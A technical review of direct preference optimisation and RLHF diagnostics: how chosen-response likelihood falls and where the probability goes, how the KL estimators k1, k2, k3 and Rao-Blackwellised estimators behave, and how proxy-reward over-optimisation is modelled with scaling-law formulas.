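The harmful gains were mostly brief. In the runs that trained OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average after five steps. By step 25, lower-case "no" had gained 90 points, and no form of "yes" was among the three tokens that had gained most. When Razin and colleagues replaced DPO with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant with a fixed target for the log-probability gap, "Yes" was still up by 50 points at step 25, but "no" had overtaken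 it by step 100. The same run could therefore look catastrophic or benign, depending on the checkpoint an engineer kept.

Some of the falls in the table were also temporary. In Gemma's runs against "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44 partway through but ended 84 percentage points above where it started.

According to Razin and colleagues, tokens with the opposite meaning to the chosen one can gain probability because training moves the hidden state along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' output vectors. If the two tokens are similar, much of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token. For Gemma's "No" and "Never", the difference had a length of 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. These lengths don't reliably predict harm, however. They were almost the same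 for OLMo's two token pairs, but tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability in only one of them.

With full responses, it is much harder to predict which ones will gain likelihood. Razin and colleagues found a harmful case in refusal training, but they also note that DPO has improved instruction following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often benign for instruction following.

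### When a lower likelihood is harmless or useful

A preference label only ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, so the chosen response may still be worse than what the model already writes. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues that DPO can hurt a model by raising the likelihood of such responses.

Preference pairs can be useful even when the chosen responses come from a weaker model than the one being tuned. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tuned the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on pairs whose chosen responses came from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The smaller model scored 11.4 points lower on average across benchmarks, but tuning on these pairs raised the larger model's average by 2.1 points. The larger model learned from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. When the chosen responses are this weak, a fall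 in their likelihood could mean that the model is moving towards better ones.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Shi, Land and colleagues give the most direct evidence that a moderate fall in chosen likelihood can help. They trained Cohere's 7B and 35B Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops pushing the chosen and rejected responses apart once the gap between them reaches a set size. They tried six values of each method's main setting. During training they measured the likelihood of held-out chosen responses, and they used a reward model to compare the policy's responses to 433 prompts with those of other models.

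Results tended to be best at intermediate likelihoods, not where the chosen likelihood was highest and the rejected likelihood lowest. A curve with a peak or trough fitted the relationship between chosen likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line at both model sizes. Response length is unlikely to explain this, because it had no significant correlation with chosen likelihood.

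Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to diversity. Models with lower chosen likelihoods used a wider range of phrases across their outputs, and early in training this coincided with higher win probabilities. But models with higher chosen likelihoods scored better on two sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions, so a fall in likelihood could accompany worse factual recall even as open-ended answers improved.

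These correlations don't establish that lowering the chosen likelihood by itself improves a model, because the runs and checkpoints also differed in other ways, such as how strongly the loss pushed responses apart. The results also depend on what the judge, a reward model, scores highly.

Shi and colleagues suggest two signs that the fall has gone too far. One is that the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens stops rising and starts to fall. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.8 and one alternative has 0.2. As the probabilities move to 0.5 each, the entropy rises from 0.72 to 1 bit, and as they move on to 0.1 and 0.9, it falls to 0.47. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often started to fall at about the same time as the win probability.

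The other warning sign is a fall in the combined probability of those ten tokens, which makes sampling more likely to pick an irrelevant token. This happened in the hinge-loss runs, where quality declined even though entropy kept rising, so an engineer who watched only entropy would have missed the decline.

### When protecting the chosen response helps

Preventing a fall in the chosen response's likelihood makes more sense when few other responses are as good. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* notes that several groups have seen DPO reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. In these tasks, probability lost by the chosen response is more likely to go to a wrong answer.

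In 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty to keep the chosen response's likelihood high relative to the reference model. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they proposed it because DPO could reduce accuracy when the two responses in a pair differed by only a few edits. In the earlier example, such a penalty would apply to model A but not to model B, although their DPO losses were equal.

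Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used a simpler addition, the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the response's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets this loss as DPO with a minimum allowed value for the average chosen log-likelihood. With a fixed $\alpha$, the engineer chooses how strongly to penalize a drop in that average and doesn't set the minimum directly.

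Pang and colleagues tested the loss on GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems. Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't. The table compares one round of training that used the added term with alternatives.

| Training | Chosen log-likelihood | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting value | 55.6% |
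| DPO | Fell | 61.8% |
| SFT on chosen responses, then DPO | Fell further during DPO | 60.3% |
| SFT on chosen responses | Rose | 65.2% |
| DPO with the added term | Rose | 73.1% |

The added term raised accuracy by more than 11 points over plain DPO on the same pairs, although the margin grew with and without the term. This is good evidence that keeping the chosen response's likelihood from falling can help when answers are clearly right or wrong. But plain DPO still improved on the starting model while the chosen likelihood fell, so displacement here made the improvement smaller but didn't cause a net loss.

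Raising the likelihood of the chosen solutions wasn't enough on its own. SFT on them also raised the likelihood of the rejected solutions, probably because correct and incorrect solutions share a lot of text. The best model raised the likelihood of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones.

Results in general chat are less clear. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the rejected response's reward by a factor below 1, which weakens the push against that response. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback and tested them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored their answers out of ten.

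| Factor | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

With a factor of 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the log-likelihood of the chosen responses was about 1.4 nats per token higher. This adds up to a very large difference over a full response, but the MT-Bench score was slightly lower for Llama and the same for Qwen. A factor of 0.5 protected the likelihood of the chosen responses even more strongly, and both models gave clearly worse answers.

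Yang and colleagues also report that their method beat DPO in direct comparisons when the factor was close to 1. But the judge in those comparisons was shown a reference answer from the dataset and considered how close each response was to it. This favours a method designed to keep the model near the chosen responses.

Preference tuning can also improve a model without protecting the likelihood of chosen responses. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a modified DPO loss improved performance while the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. It still adds a likelihood term, out of concern that rapid changes in the output distribution could be unstable.

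### A positive chosen reward as a checkpoint signal

Tang found that the sign of the average chosen reward was more useful than the margin or pairwise accuracy for choosing among 16 DPO configurations of a customer-service agent. The agent used Qwen 3.5 9B, and its 375 test tasks involved looking up and changing records for airline, retail, telecoms and banking customers.

The preference data came from the agent's own attempts at these tasks. Tang found points where a successful attempt and a failed one took different actions, then labelled the successful attempt's action as chosen. This produced 161 pairs. Tang gives full figures for three configurations:

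| Training | Chosen reward | Margin | Pairwise accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Improved in three of four areas |
| 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 150 steps, higher learning rate, lower β | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Lost existing airline and retail skills |

According to Tang, the pattern held across all 16 configurations. Those with a positive chosen reward improved the agent, and those with a negative one made it lose skills. Accuracy was almost the same in the three runs above.

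A plausible reason the signal worked here is that, at a given point in a customer-service task, few actions may be as good as the one that led to success. An agent that becomes less likely to look up the right booking will probably do something less useful instead. In open-ended chat, the model can give many other good responses.

The evidence for zero as a threshold is nevertheless weak. The best configuration's chosen reward was barely above zero, and its average reward on the benchmark rose only from 0.338 to 0.355. Tang tested one model, reported no error bars, and used the same set of tasks for training data and evaluation. A positive chosen reward also doesn't guarantee a useful change, since the Manacá run had one and its text stayed the same.

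Numerical precision can change the sign of the chosen reward. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the same trained weights gave an average chosen reward of +0.05 on a base model compressed to 4 bits and −0.03 on the uncompressed one. Tang also trained on a 4-bit base model, so a chosen reward of +0.03 from that setup may be negative in the deployed agent. Engineers who use the signal should calculate it at the precision they plan to deploy and treat values near zero as uncertain.

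### A flat chosen reward with damaged skills

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also shows that a stable chosen reward doesn't rule out serious damage. The study trained Qwen 3.5 4B on questions about company filings, using a per-token version of DPO with an added likelihood term. It repeated the run with eight random seeds and tested three skills with 160 questions each.

During training, the average chosen reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05 while the margin grew to about 7. More than 96% of that margin came from lowering the rejected responses. The three skills changed by very different amounts:

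| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Log-likelihood change of correct answers, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 nats |
| Write a tool call in JSON, a structured data format | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 nats |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 nats |

Accuracy on the sorting task fell in every seed, ending between 49% and 77%. Early on, much of the drop came from invented category names, which appeared in about 20% of answers when the margin reached 3. That share was down to 11% at the end, but the share of answers with a valid but wrong category kept rising, to 26%.

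The chosen reward did not reflect this because it was computed on the preference pairs, which contained long analyses and tool calls but no category labels. An added likelihood term protects the responses it trains on, but other skills can still change. The study had no comparison run without the term, so it is unclear whether the term reduced the damage or contributed to it.

Scoring the correct answers to the test questions did reveal a problem, as the last column of the table shows. Larger falls in log-likelihood went with larger losses in accuracy, but the size of the fall is a poor guide to the size of the loss. Correct tool calls lost about 70% as much log-likelihood per token as correct category labels, while accuracy on tool calls fell only a ninth as much. An average also can't distinguish a small fall on every question from a large fall on some of them.

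For the extraction task, the study also scored answers that named the wrong section or company, which makes the scores easier to interpret. These wrong answers lost 0.34 to 0.47 nats per token, while the correct answers lost 0.10 to 0.23. The correct answers therefore became more likely relative to these particular mistakes, which fits the almost unchanged accuracy. The study made no such comparison for the other two tasks.

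### Measuring where the probability went

The likelihood curve becomes evidence of harm or benefit when an engineer also measures the probability of giving any acceptable response. If $G$ is the set of acceptable responses to a prompt, the relevant change is

$$\Delta_G = \sum_{y \in G} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \sum_{y \in G} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The chosen response contributes only one term to each sum. In the three-response example, its probability falls by 0.20 in every case, but $\Delta_G$ is +0.299 if the other response is acceptable and −0.20 if it isn't.

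For one-token answers, an engineer can add up the probabilities of every form of "yes". For longer responses, the practical method is to sample from the reference model and the current checkpoint on the same held-out prompts, then have people or a reliable judge mark which responses are acceptable. With 400 independent samples from each model and an acceptance rate near 70%, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to detect the harmful change in the example. The engineer can also read the judged samples to see which kinds of responses have replaced the chosen ones.

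The prompts should include skills that the preference data don't cover, such as the category labels in the filings study. Repeating the measurement at several checkpoints also helps, since the harmful answers in Razin and colleagues' experiments appeared and disappeared within 100 steps.

Sampling several responses to each prompt gives more information about what the model can still produce. *Thomson* (2026) describes a DPO run, again with an added SFT loss, in which the developers measured the reward attainable with different numbers of samples on held-out prompts. The tuned model did better than the starting model at every number they tried. If it had done better with one sample but worse with many, that would have meant that good responses the starting model could reach had become harder to find.

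Sampling often misses rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous response once in 1,000 attempts, 400 samples will miss it about two-thirds of the time. An engineer can also write examples of dangerous responses and track their likelihoods alongside those of good responses to the same prompts. If the dangerous responses became more likely, that would be a reason to draw more samples on those prompts, even if the overall acceptance rate hadn't changed.

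## KL divergence: how it is estimated and what the estimate means

Sampling from the reference model and the tuned policy shows which responses have become more likely. KL divergence summarises the difference between the two models in one number, which reinforcement-learning runs usually log at every step. Researchers use that number to limit optimisation and to predict forgetting, but the logged value is an estimate, and some estimation methods can be badly wrong.

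### Two directions, single tokens and whole responses

Swapping the two distributions in a KL divergence changes the result. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The log-ratio of policy to reference is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for A and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for B. The two divergences are

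$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 0.8(0.470) + 0.2(-0.916) = 0.193$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = 0.5(-0.470) + 0.5(0.916) = 0.223$$

The RLHF objective uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which most papers call the reverse KL, with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ as the forward KL. A few papers swap the names, so it's worth checking the formula.

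For a response of several tokens, the KL divergence is a sum of next-token divergences, averaged over the text that the policy writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Suppose A and B are the first tokens of longer responses. The two models agree on everything that follows A but diverge by 1 nat after B. The policy writes B 20% of the time, so the divergence for the whole response is the first token's 0.193 nats plus 0.2 × 1, or 0.393 nats.

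KL divergence is summed over the tokens in a response, so longer responses tend to have a larger KL divergence. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response contributes 10 nats and a 400-token response contributes 20. A KL curve can therefore rise just because responses are getting longer, unless the software divides by the number of tokens.

The KL divergence over whole responses is an average over every possible response, so it can't be computed exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token sequences. Training software instead estimates the divergence by averaging over a batch of responses just sampled from the policy.

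### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described the three estimators that most libraries offer. For a response $y$ sampled from the policy, let $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Then

$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

In the two-response example, where the true value is 0.193, they give:

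| Estimator | Sample is A (80%) | Sample is B (20%) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

The simplest estimator, $k_1$, is the log-ratio. It is unbiased (its expected value is the true KL divergence), but a single sample of B gives a negative number, even though a KL divergence can't be negative. With four samples, the average is below zero about 18% of the time, so a brief negative reading in a log isn't necessarily a bug.

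$k_2$ squares the log-ratio, which removes the negative values but introduces a bias. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the average of $k_2$ is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL divergence. Here the two terms are 0.154 and 0.019, which total 0.172 after rounding.

The third estimator, $k_3$, adds $\rho - 1$ to $k_1$. The ratio $\rho$ averages to one over the policy's responses, so the added term cancels much of the noise without changing the average. The estimator is also never negative, because $\log \rho$ never exceeds $\rho - 1$.

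The advantage of $k_2$ and $k_3$ over $k_1$ depends on how far the policy has moved. Schulman compared the three estimators on two normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.4 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. When the true KL was 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.7 times for $k_3$, and the bias of $k_2$ had grown from 0.2% to 25%.

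At larger divergences, $k_3$ can be the worst choice. Suppose the policy moves on to 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, which makes the true KL 0.637. The value of $k_3$ is now 0.188 for a sample of A and 45.1 for a sample of B, so over two-thirds of its average comes from a response the policy produces 1% of the time. About 60% of 50-sample batches contain no B. In those batches $k_3$ averages 0.188, less than a third of the true value, while $k_1$ averages 0.683.

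*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reports a similar problem in a GPT-2 model tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. Using 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts, Amini and colleagues estimated the KL divergence at 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, $k_1$ had a standard deviation of 0.16, while $k_3$, applied to whole responses, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The spread came from rare negative reviews to which the reference model assigned high probability, and Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing $\rho$. Libraries commonly apply $k_3$ to one token at a time, which avoids multiplying the ratios over a long response.

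### The right value with the wrong gradient

Training software also uses these formulas to apply the KL penalty. It can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. The two methods change the weights differently, even when the estimator is unbiased.

Changing the policy affects the KL divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy generates it. Differentiating a KL estimate in the loss accounts only for the change in log-ratios, while placing the estimate in the reward accounts only for the change in frequencies. Whether the missing part matters depends on the estimator.

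The two-response example makes this concrete. Let the policy have one adjustable number, the score of A relative to B. At the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the gradient of the true KL with respect to that score is 0.222. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive number pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The average gradients are:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
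|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.222 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | −0.050 | 0.222 |
| $k_3$ | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Only $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss give the correct gradient. Putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise but does not restrain the policy on average. The value of 0.300 for $k_3$ in the loss is the gradient of the forward KL.

In this example, using $k_3$ as the penalty in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model instead of back towards it. It penalises a sample of B by 0.584 and a sample of A by only 0.095, so training makes B, which has already become rare, even rarer. By contrast, $k_1$ gives a sample of B a bonus of 0.916.

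In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) derived the results for the loss in general and found the incorrect versions in several open-source projects. They first tested these versions on a toy problem with 100 possible responses, where the only goal was to reduce the KL divergence. With $k_1$ in the loss, the divergence drifted upwards, and with $k_3$ it fell more slowly than with the correct gradient.

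They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a KL penalty. Using $k_3$ in the loss produced nearly the same reward at a given KL divergence as using the correct gradient, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the forward and reverse KL are almost equal. The two methods differed clearly when they trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model, because the two models start much further apart. The token-level $k_3$ loss made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

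A forward KL penalty also has a different optimum. Tang and Munos give the best policy under it as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a β of 0.1. Under the usual reverse KL penalty, the best policy gives the worse response a probability of about 0.005%. Under the forward penalty, it keeps that response at 4.8%. A log of $k_3$ values would estimate the reverse KL in both runs, so the name and formula of the curve don't tell an engineer which penalty shaped the policy.

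### What happened in training runs

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using RLOO and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

With $k_3$ in the reward, both models partly or completely collapsed at every value of β. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was unstable at some values for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. This term averages to zero, but Shah and colleagues suggest that its noise was enough to disrupt training. Training was stable in the other two arrangements, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss. The latter is the standard choice in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models.

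Putting $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than putting $k_3$ in the loss. At a β of 0.05, the average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Putting $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient (−0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222 in the example), and a Qwen model trained that way also beat the one with $k_3$ in the loss alone.

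The correct gradient itself may not have produced these gains. Scores in the main experiments generally rose as β fell, and on a separate code-reasoning task the run with no KL penalty did best. If $k_3$ in the loss restrains the policy more strongly at the same β, that alone would lower its scores. The forward KL did stay lower in the runs with $k_3$ in the loss, although Shah and colleagues say this doesn't directly explain the gap. The experiments also used answers that software could check. Preference tuning relies on a reward model that the policy can exploit, so restraint may be more valuable there.

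Using $k_3$ in the loss can also produce very large gradients from rare samples. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, one sample of B contributes 48.5 to the gradient of $k_3$, compared with 3.9 for $k_2$. According to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a commentary on DeepSeek's technical report, the company replaced the standard $k_3$ because its gradients can grow without limit when the policy's probability is far below the reference model's.

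In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) encountered the same exponential term in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. They applied each estimator to whole responses in the loss and trained on Sudoku puzzles. Rewards rose steadily with $k_2$, stagnated with $k_3$, and collapsed to zero midway through training with $k_1$. Their models' likelihoods are only approximate, so the comparison doesn't apply directly to ordinary language models, but it is consistent with the calculations above.

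### Rao-Blackwellised estimation

The three estimators use only the probability of the token that the policy happened to write, although both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues use all of these probabilities. At each position in a sampled response, they calculate the next-token KL divergence exactly, and then add up the results:

$$\hat D_{\mathrm{RB}} = \sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\big(\log p_t(v) - \log q_t(v)\big)$$

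Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give token $v$ at position $t$. The method is named after the Rao-Blackwell theorem, which implies that replacing part of a random estimate with its exact average can't increase the variance. The estimate is unbiased and never negative. In the example with one-token responses, it is 0.193 whichever response the policy generates. For longer responses, the estimate still has some sampling error because it depends on which earlier tokens were sampled.

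This lowered the standard deviation on the film reviews from 0.16 to 0.11. The variance roughly halved, so an engineer would need about half as many samples for the same precision.

Amini and colleagues also derived a matching gradient estimator and compared it with the ordinary one based on $k_1$ in five RLOO runs each. Rewards and KL divergences varied widely across the runs with the ordinary estimator but were consistent across the runs with the new one. The researchers also trained 18 models with each estimator at different values of β. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% used the new estimator. These experiments used a small model and a simple sentiment reward, so the benefit could be different for a large assistant.

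Calculating each next-token KL divergence exactly adds little computing time, but it requires the full next-token distributions of both models. Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient* that modern vocabularies contain 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, so storing these distributions takes a lot of memory. They calculate the divergence exactly for only the most likely tokens, typically 32, and estimate the rest from one extra sample. A correction term keeps the estimates of each next-token divergence and its gradient unbiased.

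Zhang and Ba's results suggest that using the exact gradient of the whole-response KL doesn't always train the best model. That gradient penalises each token for all the divergence that follows it, which can be a long stretch of text in a reasoning model. They recommend penalising each token only for its own divergence. On seven question-answering datasets where the model could use a search engine, their token-level version averaged 34.8%, compared with 10.6% for WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty. This compares two complete methods, so the type of penalty may not account for the whole difference. With the 32-token estimator, the forward KL also did better than the reverse KL used in the RLHF objective, at 42.3% against 36.4%.

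Zhang and Ba replace the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's recent weights. The KL curve then measures the policy's divergence from that average, which can stay low while the policy moves steadily away from the SFT model. Measuring the total drift requires keeping a copy of the SFT model and computing the divergence from it separately.

### Why a DPO log contains no estimate of this kind

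Dividing the implicit rewards in a DPO log by β gives log-ratios, but on dataset responses, so their average isn't a $k_1$ estimate. If the reference model wrote the responses, A and B each make up half of the data, and the average log-ratio is

$$0.5(0.470) + 0.5(-0.916) = -0.223$$

This is the negative of the forward KL, and the same identity explains the average drift in DPO rewards. The average of $k_1$ over the policy's own responses would instead be +0.193.

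If another source $\mu$ wrote the responses, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The average log-ratio is positive if the policy matches the data better than the reference model does, and negative if it matches worse. For the same policy, a dataset with 90% A gives +0.331, and one with about 66% A gives zero. The average can therefore be near zero even when the policy has moved away from its starting point.

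Switching to $k_3$ doesn't solve the problem, because on responses from the reference model it averages 0.339, which matches neither the forward nor the reverse KL. The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* function warns that if the tokens come from any source other than the policy, the result "no longer estimates either KL divergence".

In principle, an engineer could correct for the source by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the source. In the example, weights of 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B recover 0.193. But with full responses, a log-probability difference of 30 nats gives a weight of about 10 trillion or its inverse, so a few responses would determine the whole estimate.

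The practical solution is still to sample from the DPO checkpoint, as Rafailov and colleagues did. Amini and colleagues' results suggest that this takes a manageable amount of compute. With one response to each of 512 prompts, $k_1$ would usually fall within about 0.3 nats of the true value of 6.76. That margin covers only the randomness of the responses, and a different set of prompts could have a different KL divergence.

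### What even an exact value leaves out

If a reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, a policy that gives A 0.8 and B 0.2 has a KL divergence of 0.193 nats from it, and so does a policy that gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. If A is accurate and B is invented, the first policy is better than the reference model and the second is worse, despite their equal KL divergence.

The total also doesn't show where in a response the change occurred. Suppose the reference model begins its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 99% of the time, and training reduces this to 1%. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, and nothing else changes, the total is 4.5 nats. The same total could come from small shifts at 200 tokens, each no larger than a change from 50% to 61% in the probability of choosing one of two near-synonyms.

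Averaging the KL over prompts can hide even the reversal. If it affects 2% of the prompts and the policy is unchanged on the others, the average is only 0.09 nats. Plotting the KL separately for different kinds of prompts, and for the first few tokens of each response, would make the reversal much easier to find.

Rare responses barely affect the total KL divergence. If a dangerous response goes from one in 100,000 attempts to one in 1,000, it becomes 100 times as likely but adds only about 0.004 nats. Samples also tend to miss such responses. Rao-Blackwellised estimation only partly solves this, because it accounts for every possible next token but not for what would follow the tokens the policy didn't sample.

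The reverse KL is also insensitive to responses that the policy has stopped giving. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers express uncertainty, and training cuts this to 0.01% while leaving the relative probabilities of the other answers unchanged. The reverse KL is 0.105 nats, and the policy's own samples will almost never include an uncertain answer. The forward KL is 0.596 nats. An engineer can estimate it by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring them under both models. The responses whose likelihood has fallen most will show which kinds of answer the policy has stopped giving.

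## Rising reward and declining quality as the model moves away from its reference

KL divergence doesn't show whether a policy's responses have improved. In reinforcement learning against a reward model, responses often get better at first and then worse, while their scores keep rising. Quality falls in the later stage because the policy has found responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this stage over-optimisation. They distinguish the proxy reward, the score that training maximises, from the gold reward, a better measure of the quality that the proxy stands in for.

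### A reward model in the role of human judges

A training log normally contains only the proxy reward, and using human judges to measure quality throughout a run is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they treated as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a policy from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and scored its responses with both reward models.

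They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes $n$ responses and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence between the kept responses and ordinary ones has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Keeping the best of 16 responses gives 1.8 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9 and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0.

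With both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues described the gold curves with two formulas, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit alone. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

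### Calculating the peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the exponent is 1, so the peak is at $d = e$, or about 2.72, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. The table shows the gain, in standard deviations of the gold reward, at this and other points on the curve.

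| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.12 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

The peak is broad. The gain is at least 92% of its maximum anywhere between 4 and 15 nats from the reference, so an engineer doesn't need to stop at exactly the right step. But by 55 nats, the policy is no better than when it started.

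The peak's position is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. A KL limit that suits one reward model can therefore be much too high or too low for another.

In the PPO experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ stayed about the same. Fitting the proxies to more comparisons also helped, although those fitted to fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

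Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward by themselves. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any gain in proxy reward is real, so the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the decline mostly comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

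New labels can correct such errors. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to several rounds of training, each with a new reward model. If every round followed the same curve, two rounds would double the peak gain, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

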